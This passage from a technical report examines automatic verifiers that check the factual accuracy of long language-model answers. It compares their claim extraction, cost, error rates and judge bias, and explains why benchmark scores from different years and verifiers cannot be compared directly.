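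The number of claims that pass the filter depends heavily on the kind of text. Using GPT-4 to extract claims, VeriScore found 2.08 per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in answers to prompts from users' ChatGPT conversations, and 0.03 in short stories.

Three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The test favoured VeriScore because Song and colleagues asked them to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce. The researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the worst claims.

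The annotators did find a real weakness in SAFE, which splits answers too finely. It turned one description of Longwood House into four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, the other three must be too, so SAFE counts one fact four times. Wan and colleagues found fault with 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one answer about theories of knowledge, many of them for repeating other claims.

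*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which a claim loses part of its meaning. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 prompts and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims lacked a condition. For example, one answer said the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition. The annotators also found that SAFE had missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer about causes, conditions or timing, compared with 24.5 facts that it extracted.

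VeriFact starts from SAFE's list of claims and looks for words in the answer that no claim covers. Three language models then check for incomplete claims and missing relations. If any of them flags a problem, a model rewrites the claim or adds a new one. In the sample paragraph, VeriFact would ideally restore the claim that Curie's work with radium caused her death. The extra step raises the claim count, with VeriFact extracting 32.3 claims per answer compared with 24.2 for FActScore's splitter.

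Liu and colleagues tested the repairs on answers where SAFE often went wrong. GPT-4o classified 56.7% of SAFE's claims in these answers as incomplete, compared with 22.5% of VeriFact's. GPT-4o is also one of the three models VeriFact uses to look for problems, so it was partly assessing its own work. That probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, since a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still reduced the figure to 26.3%.

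Incomplete claims tend to raise a model's score. When annotators completed them by hand, 24.9% received a different verdict, mostly changing from "supported" to another verdict. The effect is probably modest for ordinary answers, because if about 13% of claims are incomplete and a quarter of those change verdict, completing them would alter roughly 3% of all verdicts. Liu and colleagues don't report what VeriFact costs to run, but they acknowledge that its many model calls make it expensive.

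### Reading full pages with fewer calls: FaStfact

Wan and colleagues designed FaStfact to make checking more efficient and give the judge more evidence. Its extractor reads all or a large part of the answer at once, which makes it less likely to list the same fact twice. The number of claims came closest to human counts when the extractor read at least 28 sentences at a time.

As the extractor lists each claim, it labels the claim from memory as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, or marks it as uncertain. FaStfact accepts a definite label if the extractor gave it a high enough probability, and otherwise searches the web. The claim that Curie was born in Warsaw would probably be accepted without a search. Skipping searches saves time, but a false belief common in training texts could mislead both the model that wrote the answer and the one checking it.

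For claims that need a search, FaStfact downloads whole web pages and selects the most relevant parts. The pages averaged 7,054 words, compared with 24 for the snippets that other systems use. In an example from Wan and colleagues, VeriScore could not determine from snippets whether the global smartphone market grew by 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. FaStfact found a table of yearly sales and correctly rejected the claim, but for the weak reason that growth had varied from year to year. It could have calculated from the same table that growth averaged about 37% a year.

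Reading full pages instead of search snippets may not often help settle a claim. Song and colleagues read the full pages behind the search results for 15 claims that people had been unable to settle from snippets. They could then confirm only one. Two were too vague to check, and further searching found weak evidence against one of the other 12. The sample is small, but it suggests that many undecided claims are hard to check for reasons other than the length of the snippets.

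FaStfact also changes how recall works. If S is the number of supported claims and K′ is the number of claims that annotators found in that particular answer, the formula is:

R = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

The constant γ controls how quickly the score falls as S moves away from K′. Wan and colleagues wanted to stop long-winded answers from earning full recall and to avoid a K that depends on which models are in the test. But K′ comes from the answer itself, so an answer with only two claims gets full recall if both are supported. The formula therefore no longer measures whether the answer covers what a reader wants to know.

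### What each design costs

The number of model calls and searches can be calculated from an answer's length. Rajendhran and colleagues report an average of 14 sentences and 23 claims per answer. The table applies the call counts that Wan and colleagues derived for each system to an answer of that length. The calculation assumes that SAFE searches twice per claim, and that FaStfact reads the whole answer at once and needs to search for 10 of the 23 claims.

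| System | Calls to extract claims and write queries | Calls to judge claims | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore estimator | 14 | 23 | 0 |
| SAFE | 106 | 23 | 46 |
| VeriScore | 14 | 23 | 23 |
| FaStfact | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In practice the systems would not all extract 23 claims. Wan and colleagues measured token use by running several systems with the same underlying model on their set of 400 answers. SAFE used 49,622 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, VeriScore 22,848, FaStfact 5,615 and FacTool, an older system, 4,480. FaStfact's claim counts differed from human counts by an average of 3.4 per answer, compared with 7.3 for VeriScore, 9.1 for FacTool and 14.3 for SAFE. But the human counts came from annotators who corrected FaStfact's own lists, which probably made FaStfact look better than it would have against lists written from scratch.

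Checking claims with software can cost close to what human checking does. Song and colleagues spent $1,038, about $2.60 per answer, to check 400 GPT-4o answers with VeriScore and closed models. Min and colleagues had paid people about $4 to check each biography. Song and colleagues then trained two small open models to extract and judge the claims instead. On a single graphics processor, these models took about four hours to extract the claims from 400 answers and about two hours to judge 10,000 claims.

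Rajendhran and colleagues trained one small model to extract and judge all the claims in an answer in a single pass, using search results for each sentence. This cut the average time per answer from about 104 seconds with VeriScore to 23. They report a speedup of 6.6 times, but the ratio of those averages is closer to 4.5.

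## How reliable automatic verifiers are

Researchers test a verifier by running it on claims that people have already labelled, then comparing either overall scores or individual verdicts. A verifier can get a model's overall score almost exactly right while misjudging many claims, as long as it wrongly rejects about as many as it wrongly accepts. The same verifier may be far off on another model if those errors don't balance.

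### The FActScore estimator

Min and colleagues report that their estimator's overall score is off by less than 2 percentage points, but no single version of it is that accurate for all three systems whose biographies people had checked. With LLaMA as the judge and the hidden-word test added, the estimate is off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. With ChatGPT as the judge and no second test, it is off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points. The reported figure comes from choosing the better version for each system, which nobody can do for a new model without checking its answers by hand. Even an error of five points is not very impressive, since a coin flip would score every system at about 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT.

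Min and colleagues also measured how well each version of the verifier identifies unsupported facts. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of the verifier's rejected facts that people had also rejected with the share of unsupported facts that it caught. The ChatGPT version scored 87.5% on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2% on ChatGPT's and 65.8% on PerplexityAI's. The LLaMA version scored lower on all three, at 83.2%, 70.5% and 53.3%, although its overall scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were closer to the human ones.

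This is because ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly accepting unsupported facts, which pushed the scores up. The LLaMA version made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and largely cancelled out. ChatGPT's mistakes also cancelled out for PerplexityAI, where its estimate was only 0.8 points off, so it must have rejected roughly the right number of facts. But its F1 was 65.8%, so about a third of the facts it rejected were probably supported, and it probably accepted about a third of the unsupported ones.

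Poor retrieval caused most of the 30 wrong ChatGPT verdicts that researchers examined. In 21, the Wikipedia passages contained no direct evidence about the fact. In five, other passages distracted the judge, and in only one, the judge misread the right passage. Judges can also rely on a stereotype instead of the evidence. LLaMA labeled as true the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

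### Why errors cancel for one model and not for another

Let e be the true error rate, the share of a model's claims that are wrong. Let a be the verifier's false-alarm rate, the share of correct claims that it rejects, and b its miss rate, the share of wrong claims that it accepts. The correct claims make up a share 1 − e of the total, and the verifier rejects a of them. The wrong claims make up a share e, and it rejects 1 − b of them. Adding the two gives:

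observed error rate = (1 − e)a + e(1 − b) = a + e(1 − a − b)

For a verifier with false alarm rate a and miss rate b, false alarms and misses cancel when the true error rate e equals a ÷ (a + b). If a is 5% and b is 30%, that rate is 14.3%. Models with higher error rates look better than they are, and models with lower rates look worse. The verifier also multiplies every difference between models' error rates by 1 − a − b, here 0.65, so a fall in the true error rate from 40% to 20% is measured as a fall from 31% to 18%.

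The tests on FActScore's human labels show this shrinkage. In the table, the results for ChatGPT and the original LLaMA come from Min and colleagues, and those for the four newer open models come from Lage and Ostermann. The last column is PerplexityAI's lead over InstructGPT.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| ChatGPT | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 | 24.7 |
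| LLaMA with second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 20.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |

All six judges rank the three systems in the right order but understate the lead. Qwen's score is within 0.3 points of the human score for InstructGPT but 18.9 points too low for PerplexityAI, so testing it only on InstructGPT would overstate its accuracy.

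The table suggests that the rates a and b differ between systems, so a correction worked out on one model may not suit another. If the rates were constant, ChatGPT's score would lie a little over halfway between those of the other two systems in every row. Every software judge puts it 1 to 6 points higher than that. The judges were therefore more lenient with ChatGPT's facts or stricter with those of the other systems.

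### Measured false alarms and misses

Both rates can be read from the results in *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The verifier, also called MAD-Fact, runs three copies of a language model with different roles, such as critic or news author. The copies can search the web, and they discuss each claim over two rounds before voting. The researchers compared it with SAFE on five sets of claims that already had human labels. The table gives the rates for both systems with GPT-4o as the underlying model. In the version of MAD-Fact shown, each copy decides for itself whether to search.

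| Claim set | True and false claims | SAFE: false alarms | SAFE: misses | MAD-Fact: false alarms | MAD-Fact: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 472 and 159 | 26% | 10% | 24% | 20% |
| FacToolQA | 177 and 56 | 12% | 23% | 12% | 32% |
| BingCheck | 100 and 42 | 19% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| FELM-WK | 99 and 85 | 20% | 40% | 11% | 41% |
| FactEval-CN (Chinese) | 70 and 55 | 15% | 28% | 17% | 24% |

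These rates are approximate because some of the paper's other figures are slightly inconsistent with them. But they vary too much between sets for one pair of values to describe either system. SAFE missed 10% of the false claims in one set and 40% in two others.

Some false alarms come from reading a claim too strictly. One claim correctly described the MMR and chickenpox vaccines as "live but weakened". All three copies rejected it in the first round because the wording might lead people to think the vaccines could make them ill, but changed their verdict in the second round.

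Ning and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.701 between human ratings and a weighted F1 score, in which facts that several strong models mention count for more. This correlation does not measure how often the verdicts are right. The ratings came from two people, who rated the models' answers to 50 questions. The reported p-value of 0.036 fits a comparison of nine points, one for each model in the study. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The scores and the ratings probably rise together, but the interval is too wide to tell how closely.

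For the BeQu benchmark, Giordano and Razniewski tried seven judges and chose Gemma 4, a fairly small open model from Google. It agreed with people on about 80% of 200 verdicts. Agreement was 84% on the 100 verdicts about whether the reference texts supported a model's claim, and 75% on the 100 about whether a model had stated a reference fact. With only 100 verdicts, the true rate behind the 84% could be between about 76% and 90%.

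The researchers also ran two checks that needed no annotators. They first gave the judge 7,479 facts that software had extracted from the Wikipedia articles in the reference texts, and it accepted 91.5%. They then corrupted 3,065 Wikipedia facts by swapping in a detail from another subject, such as someone else's birthplace, and the judge accepted only 2.2% of these.

The judge did not accept 8.5% of the Wikipedia facts. These were mostly false alarms, even though the test was easy because the reference texts were certain to contain the evidence. It accepted only 56.2% of the facts extracted from other web pages, though some of those facts were noisy or off-topic. The 2.2% miss rate is probably also too favourable, because a detail from an unrelated subject is often easier to spot than a language model's plausible mistake.

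Some false alarms occur because the ten passages the software retrieves for a claim do not contain the fact, though it may be elsewhere in the reference texts. One model wrote that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata. The retrieved passages gave the location only as Kolkata, so the judge marked the claim as undecided.

### Tests of the whole process

The tests of single verdicts start from claims that someone has already split and, in some cases, corrected, so they leave out errors that software makes when it extracts the claims itself. Liu and colleagues found that language models are not very good at detecting such errors. When single models checked for incomplete claims and missing facts, their agreement with people averaged a kappa of only 0.33. Combining the flags of three models caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing facts that people had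 found, but it also produced more unnecessary flags.

FaStfact-Bench tests extraction and checking together. Wan and colleagues took 20 questions from each of five existing collections and had four models answer them, which gave 400 answers. Ten annotators then corrected FaStfact's claims and verdicts for each answer. The scores in the table use Wan and colleagues' own version of F1. Agreement means that FaStfact and the annotators gave a claim the same label (supported, not supported or irrelevant).

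| Source of questions | Human score | FaStfact score | Difference | Agreement on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 0.522 | 0.677 | +0.155 | 87.5% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 0.802 | 0.776 | −0.026 | 91.8% |
| LongFact | 0.833 | 0.808 | −0.025 | 93.4% |
| HelloBench | 0.889 | 0.774 | −0.115 | 96.0% |
| ExpertQA | 0.901 | 0.858 | −0.043 | 95.6% |
| All 400 answers | 0.792 | 0.780 | −0.012 | 92.9% |

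The overall difference of 0.012 is small only because the overestimate for biographies offsets underestimates for the other four sources. The average absolute difference across the five sources is 0.073, six times as large. FaStfact's scores were too high where the answers were worst and too low where they were better, as the formula for the observed error rate would predict.

A verifier can judge individual claims accurately and still produce an inaccurate score. FaStfact's verdicts agreed most with human verdicts on HelloBench, which has the longest answers, but its score there was 0.115 too low. The score depends on the number of claims, and FaStfact's count for those answers differed from the human count by 5.7 on average.

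The same test gave SAFE a score of 0.960 and VeriScore 0.899, both well above the human score of 0.792. SAFE's result is puzzling, because its claim counts were off by 14 per answer and the formula is meant to penalise such errors. Wan and colleagues may have calculated recall differently for the other systems. The paper elsewhere gives the overall human score as 0.777. The two human scores differ by 0.015, more than FaStfact's stated error of 0.012, so that error figure can't be treated as precise. These comparisons, like the claim counts, probably favour FaStfact.

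### When software and people disagree

When a verifier and an annotator disagree, the annotator may be wrong. SAFE's developers argued this about their system in 2024. According to Ning and colleagues' summary of the results, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements.

The 72% agreement rate doesn't show which side is more accurate, so that comparison depends on the 100 disputed claims. If they are typical, SAFE was wrong on 24% of the disputed 28%, or 6.7% of all claims, and the crowd workers were wrong on at least 21% of all claims. Any mistakes that both made on the same claim would add to both error rates, but a sample of disagreements leaves them out. Even on this favourable reading, SAFE is right on at most 93% of claims.

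Ning and colleagues also do not report who settled each dispute or what sources that person used. The choice of sources can determine the outcome. For instance, an annotator told to use only Wikipedia should reject the claim that Hibo Wardere published a memoir, while a verifier that searches the web should accept it. If the person settling the dispute can also search the web, the verifier is judged right even though the annotator followed the instructions.

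Verdicts also depend on how strictly a claim is judged. Min and colleagues attribute 11% of the disagreements between their annotators to differences in strictness. For example, one biography called a building the first in Edmonton with LEED certification, a standard for environmentally friendly construction. Wikipedia describes it as the first to achieve LEED Gold, one level of that certification, so only a lenient judge would accept the claim.

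Still, software could plausibly beat annotators, because a wide search would prevent some of their mistakes. One annotator missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, because the information was in a table on the England team's page. The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues also corrected many of their labels after reading a software checker's reasoning.

A fair comparison of an automatic verifier with human annotators would give both the same sources and hide from the judge which verdict came from the software. It would also include claims on which the two agree, to find the errors they share. Until someone tests a verifier this way, low agreement with people, such as the 75% that OpenAI reports for its own grader, could mean that the software is less accurate than the annotators, more accurate, or applying a different standard.

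### Judges that grade their own family

A judge may score models from its own family too highly, because models with similar training can have learned the same errors. This bias could have affected the BeQu results, in which Google's Gemma 4 judged 20 models, including three older Gemma models and three of Google's Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash came first with an F1 of 0.452, but Gemma 3 4B came last with 0.093, so the judge did not consistently favour Google's models.

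A smaller bias could still affect close results, such as GPT-5.4's 0.402 against Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.390. Regrading the same claims with the other six candidate judges would test for this, since none of them come from Google and only one comes from OpenAI. Their verdicts agreed fairly well with Gemma's (average kappa 0.721). If Google's models scored lower relative to the others under these judges, that would be evidence of bias.

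In an extreme case from the FActScore tests, Min and colleagues had judges decide from memory, without any Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT gave its own biographies 90.1%, while humans gave them 58.3%. It gave InstructGPT's 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from humans, and PerplexityAI's 74.8%, close to the human score of 71.5%. It therefore ranked PerplexityAI last, although the human scores showed it was the most accurate of the three systems.

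LLaMA also ranked PerplexityAI last when judging from memory, probably because neither judge had memorised many of the facts that PerplexityAI found by searching. But LLaMA's scores for the two OpenAI models were within 8 points of the human scores. ChatGPT's much larger overestimates would be expected if it had learned some of the same falsehoods as InstructGPT, though a general tendency to accept claims could explain part of them. When ChatGPT was given Wikipedia passages, its overestimate for its own biographies fell from 32 points to 7. Good evidence therefore seems to remove most of the problem, while a verifier that accepts some claims from memory, as FaStfact does, remains more vulnerable to it.

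Mixing judges from several model families did not help in the one test that Ning and colleagues ran. They replaced a jury of three GPT-4o-mini models with one each of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku. On all four sets of claims tested, the mixed jury missed more false claims, by 2 to 7 percentage points, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Its members also misled one another more often during the discussion. The results are not broken down by which model wrote the claims, so they do not show whether the mixed jury treated model families more fairly.

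### Differences near 1%

False alarms matter much more when a model makes few errors than when it makes many. The table applies the 5% false-alarm rate and 30% miss rate from the earlier example to 100 claims.

| True error rate | Correct claims rejected | Wrong claims rejected | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.0 | 28.0 | 31.0% |
| 20% | 4.0 | 14.0 | 18.0% |
| 2% | 4.9 | 1.4 | 6.3% |
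| 1% | 4.95 | 0.7 | 5.65% |

Halving the true error rate lowers the rate the verifier measures by 42% when the true rate starts at 40%, but by only 10% when it starts at 2%. At the lower rate, most of the claims the verifier rejects are correct.

BingCheck shows that this is a realistic problem. The full collection has 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, an error rate of 1.2%. Ning and colleagues used only 100 of the true claims to make their test more balanced. If MAD-Fact performed as it did on that test, it would reject about 358 true claims and 29 false ones from the full collection, giving a measured error rate of 10.7%, about nine times the true one.

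In principle, a researcher who knows a and b can recover the true rate:

e = (observed error rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

For an observed rate of 6.3% and the true false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula gives the correct answer of 2%. If the researcher instead assumes a false-alarm rate of 4%, the formula gives 3.5%, and if they assume 6%, it gives 0.5%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 correct claims with reliable labels, far more than the 100 or so in most of these tests.

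The verifier's false-alarm rate must also be the same for both models. Suppose the model with a 1% error rate writes about more obscure details, which are harder to find evidence for, and this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%. That model's observed error rate is then 6.6%, so it looks worse than the model that makes twice as many errors.

Verifier errors also increase the number of claims a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between measured error rates of 6.3% and 5.65% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 21,000 claims from each model. With a perfect verifier, about 2,300 claims from each model would be enough to distinguish error rates of 2% and 1%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but errors cluster within answers, so the real numbers are higher.

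For a one-point difference to be meaningful, then, a verifier needs a false-alarm rate well below 1%, or one that researchers have measured precisely on claims from both models. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, true error rates of 2% and 1% would appear as 1.6% and 0.9%, close to the true ratio of 2 to 1. None of the verifiers tested here comes near that false-alarm rate. The lowest comparable figure is 8.5%, the share of Wikipedia facts that BeQu's judge failed to accept.

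A cheaper solution is to have people review only the claims that the software rejects. In the example, with 10,000 claims from each model, they would review about 630 from one and 565 from the other. If they correctly remove all the false alarms, 140 and 70 errors remain, which gives the correct ratio of two to one.

This works only if the verifier misses the same share of both models' errors. Checking a random sample of accepted claims is an inefficient way to find out, because 1,000 accepted claims from the model with a 2% error rate would contain only about six errors. Planting known errors among the claims would give a better estimate for the same effort, provided the planted errors resemble the mistakes each model makes.

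## Whether scores from different years can be compared

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests, because researchers often keep the prompts but replace a part of the checking software that has become expensive or unavailable. For example, Huang and Chen ran the official FActScore code with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of InstructGPT. They also checked answers to LongFact prompts against Wikipedia instead of Google results.

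Such a replacement can reverse the order of two models. InstructGPT's biographies scored 52.8 with the 2023 FActScore software and ChatGPT as the judge, while GPT-4's scored 50.1 with OpenFActScore. Anyone who saw only these two numbers would think GPT-4 slightly less accurate than the older model. But Lage and Ostermann also ran OpenFActScore on InstructGPT's stored biographies, which scored 35.9. With this third number, the change in score splits into two parts:

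change in score = difference between models + difference between verifiers

50.1 − 52.8 = (50.1 − 35.9) + (35.9 − 52.8)

−2.7 = 14.2 − 16.9

GPT-4 is 14.2 points ahead when the same software scores both models, but the change in software more than cancels this lead. The table lists seven parts of a test that can change between two published scores and shows how each change usually affects precision.

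| Part of the test | Example of a change | Usual effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Asking for more obscure details | Lowers it |
| Claim extraction | Splitting one true fact into several overlapping claims | Raises it |
| Judging model | Using a judge that wants explicit wording | Lowers it |
| Knowledge source | Searching only Wikipedia instead of the whole web | Lowers it |
| Date of the source | Checking old answers against newer pages | Lowers it where facts have changed |
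| Undecided claims | Leaving them out instead of counting them as errors | Raises it |
| Abstentions | Leaving them out instead of scoring them as zero | Raises it |

### Prompts and claim extraction

The wording of the prompt can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Giordano and Razniewski gave GPT-5.4 several prompts asking for facts about the same kinds of subjects. With an open-ended prompt, 51.7% of its claims were supported. Precision rose to 82.5% when the prompt restricted the model to a fixed list of properties from Wikidata, but recall fell from 20.7% to about 13%.

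A change in the mix of subjects could raise one model's score and lower another's. Giordano and Razniewski sorted subjects by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 37.4% in the least documented group to 48.0% in the most documented, while GPT-5.4's fell from 69.0% to 62.2%. GPT-5.4 covered much more of the reference material on well-documented subjects, so it may have included details that were harder to confirm.

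Some benchmarks change their prompts to keep them out of training data. Bang and colleagues generate 250 new questions for each run of LongWiki, their test of long answers. Over three runs, the standard deviation of a model's precision averaged 0.95 percentage points, so two runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by two points.

The method used to extract claims changes the score even when the answers stay the same. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several methods and found that FActScore depends on which one is used. With one method, the original text supported only 86% of the extracted claims, so some of the errors counted against an answer could come from the extraction software. The paper recommends removing unsupported claims and treats the score from the best extraction method as the most reliable estimate. That is sensible for a single score, but researchers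 comparing scores across years need to rescore the older answers each time they adopt a better method.

Extraction probably also explains much of the gap between FActScore and OpenFActScore. The next table compares two judges on facts that people edited and facts that software split without human correction. The last column comes from a separate set of biographies, which InstructGPT split for the ChatGPT judge and Olmo split for Gemma.

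| Biographies by | Judge | Score on human-edited facts | Score on software-split facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | ChatGPT | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| InstructGPT | Gemma | 48.8 | 35.9 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 65.1 | 71.6 |
| ChatGPT | Gemma | 60.0 | 46.5 |

The judges differed by 1 and 5 points on the human-edited facts, but by 17 and 25 points on the software-split ones. If Gemma were simply a stricter judge, the gap should be large for both kinds of facts. Having Gemma judge InstructGPT's claims from the second set would settle the question. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, uses this kind of design. It verifies every extractor's claims the same way, so differences in score come only from extraction. In a separate comparison, changing the verification method also changed the scores greatly.

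### The judging model

Giordano and Razniewski have published two versions of their BeQu results, an earlier one with Meta's Llama 4 Scout as the judge and a later one with Gemma 4. The results for GPT-5.4 differ considerably between the two.

| GPT-5.4 in BeQu | Llama 4 Scout as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 76.6% | 84.4% |
| Undecided | 22.4% | 8.9% |
| Contradicted | 1.0% | 6.7% |
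| Recall | 29.0% | 26.4% |
| F1 | 0.421 | 0.402 |

Precision rose by almost eight points, but the share of contradicted claims also rose to nearly seven times its earlier level. Gemma 4 was much more likely than Llama 4 Scout to reach a verdict, whether for or against a claim. In 44% of its undecided verdicts on models' claims, Llama 4 Scout wrote that the evidence did "not explicitly" state the fact. One such claim was that Kyrgyzstan's education ministry is in Bishkek, the capital. The retrieved passages discussed the ministry at length but did not give its address.

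The ranking changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in the earlier version with an F1 of 0.473, and Gemini 3 Flash came third with 0.444. In the later version, Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.452. Other details of the test may also have changed between the versions, so the judge may not explain every difference.

When the judge changes, differences within a series can change less than the scores themselves. The F1 scores of OpenAI's GPT models ranged from 0.196 to 0.507 in the earlier version and from 0.135 to 0.443 in the later one, a spread of about 0.31 in both. Subtracting the lowest score in one version from the highest in the other would give 0.25 or 0.37.

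### The knowledge source and its date

Huang and Chen report that replacing Google with Wikipedia had very little effect on their results. They base this on the correlation between their counts per answer and SAFE's, which was 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the two systems share 86% of the variation in supported claims but 67% in unsupported claims, so they agree less on the count that determines the error rate.

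A high correlation also doesn't mean that two systems give the same score. If, in every answer, Wikipedia supported exactly 80% of the claims that Google supported, the supported counts would correlate perfectly, but precision would be a fifth lower. Longer answers tend to have more supported and unsupported claims under any system, which pushes the correlations up. To show that two sources are interchangeable, researchers would also need to report the average difference in precision.

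Bang and colleagues' audit of LongWiki gives a rough idea of how much checking claims only against Wikipedia can lower measured precision. Annotators reviewed 500 claims and found that 5% could not be verified anywhere in Wikipedia. For another 15.4%, Wikipedia contained relevant evidence that the software failed to retrieve. The software still reached the right verdict on 6.8% of all claims in these cases, perhaps because the facts were in the judge model's training data, and the wrong verdict on the other 8.6%. If all of that 8.6% were true claims that the software rejected, better retrieval alone would raise precision by 8.6 points.

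The size of the source matters even when it includes the web. For 100 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski expanded the collection from the benchmark's 20 web documents to as many as 200. The original 20 held 41% of the information in the full 200 and 55% of the information in 50, so 50 documents would hold roughly three quarters of what 200 do.

A larger source should raise precision, because it supports more of the true claims, but lower recall, because there are more facts to cover. GPT-5.4's recall of 26.4% would fall to about 11% if the full 200 documents became the reference and its answers contained none of the additional facts. The real figure would probably be between the two. BeQu scores all models against the same 20 documents, so source size affects comparisons with other benchmarks more than comparisons within BeQu.

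The kind of document the reference facts come from also matters. Facts from ordinary web pages were noisier than those from Wikipedia, and BeQu's judge accepted only 56.2% of the web facts. A good answer would leave out the irrelevant ones, so a benchmark that takes more of its reference facts from the web would probably report lower recall for the same answers.

Scores also depend on the date of the source used to check the answers. Huang and Chen checked Llama 3 and Phi-3, both from 2024, against a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. A correct statement about an event in 2023 would count as unsupported, which puts newer models at a disadvantage. Checking old answers against the current web lowers older models' scores and exaggerates progress, because an answer may name an official who has since left office.

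Giordano and Razniewski classified 100 of their subjects by how likely the facts about them are to change. They judged that the facts would never change for 46% of the subjects, were unlikely to change for 29%, and were likely to change for the other 25%, mostly living public figures. A series could avoid most of the problem by using only stable subjects. Bang and colleagues instead let developers choose a version of Wikipedia that matches a model's training data. That suits their definition of hallucination, but successive models may then be scored against different versions.

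### Undecided claims and abstentions

Counting undecided claims as errors can change an error rate more than any plausible improvement in a model. With Llama 4 Scout as the judge, 2.1% of the claims by BeQu's 20 models were contradicted and 41.2% were undecided. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 Mini, none of the 500 sampled claims was contradicted and 37.4% were undecided, so its error rate is either zero or 37.4%, depending on whether undecided claims count as errors.

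A third option is to leave out undecided claims. With Gemma 4 as the judge, this gives GPT-5.4 a precision of 92.6%, compared with 84.4% if undecided claims count as errors and 93.3% if they count as correct.

The way a benchmark scores abstentions can also affect its results. BeQu prompts models to return an empty list for a subject they don't know, and GPT-5 Mini returned facts about at most 143 of the 200 subjects. An empty list lowers recall but not precision, because it contains no claims. A benchmark that scored empty lists as zero precision would rank cautious models much lower. In the FActScore study, scoring abstentions as zero moved ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0%.

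### Why 58% in 2023 and an error rate near 1% in 2025 do not join up

Published scores from 2023 and 2025 can't support the conclusion that errors in long factual answers became about 40 times rarer in under three years. That ratio comes from comparing two error rates. ChatGPT's FActScore of 58.3% in 2023 corresponds to an error rate of 41.7%, if every unsupported claim counts as an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports error rates near 1% for the company's best model of 2025 on long factual answers, including biographies.

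The rule for counting errors could account for a large part of the difference. ChatGPT's 41.7% includes roughly 32% unsupported facts and 10% irrelevant ones. If Wikipedia contradicted the same share of ChatGPT's unsupported facts as of PerplexityAI's (13 of the 30 examined), it contradicted only about 14% of all ChatGPT's facts. In the earlier version of BeQu, 1.0% of GPT-5.4's claims were contradicted and 23.4% were not supported. GPT-5.4's error rate is therefore about half of ChatGPT's 41.7% if unsupported claims count as errors, and about a fourteenth of ChatGPT's rate if only contradicted claims do. Neither comparison adjusts for the different prompts and judges.

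The test conditions also differed. ChatGPT wrote from memory, often about obscure people, whereas the 2025 model could search the web as it wrote. The software that graded the 2025 model could also search the web.

The grader's false alarms also limit how low a measured error rate can go. With BeQu's judge, a model that copied Wikipedia word for word would still score an error rate of about 8.5%. The 2025 model almost certainly makes fewer errors than ChatGPT did, but these two figures do not show how many fewer.

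### How to link two series

A valid link between old and new scores takes four steps:

1. Keep the old model's answers, along with the prompts, settings and dates.
2. Rescore those answers with the new verifier.
3. Score a shared set of answers, from both old and new models, with both verifiers.
4. Publish the number of supported, contradicted, undecided and irrelevant claims, and the number of abstentions.

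Stored answers matter because running a model again may not reproduce its score. Two of the experiments that used Llama 4 Scout as the judge tested Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with BeQu's standard prompt. Precision was almost the same, at 54.4% and 53.4%, but recall fell from 38.4% to 27.2%, and F1 fell from 0.450 to 0.360. This may be partly because the model returned facts about 191 subjects in the first experiment and 158 in the second. Developers also withdraw old models, after which no one can run them again.

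The shared set shows whether there is a simple conversion between the two verifiers. Lage and Ostermann's ten models provide an example. Their OpenFActScore results correlate at over 0.99 with the original scores, and a straight line through the ten pairs, using the version with ChatGPT as judge, gives:

OpenFActScore = 0.69 × FActScore − 1.0

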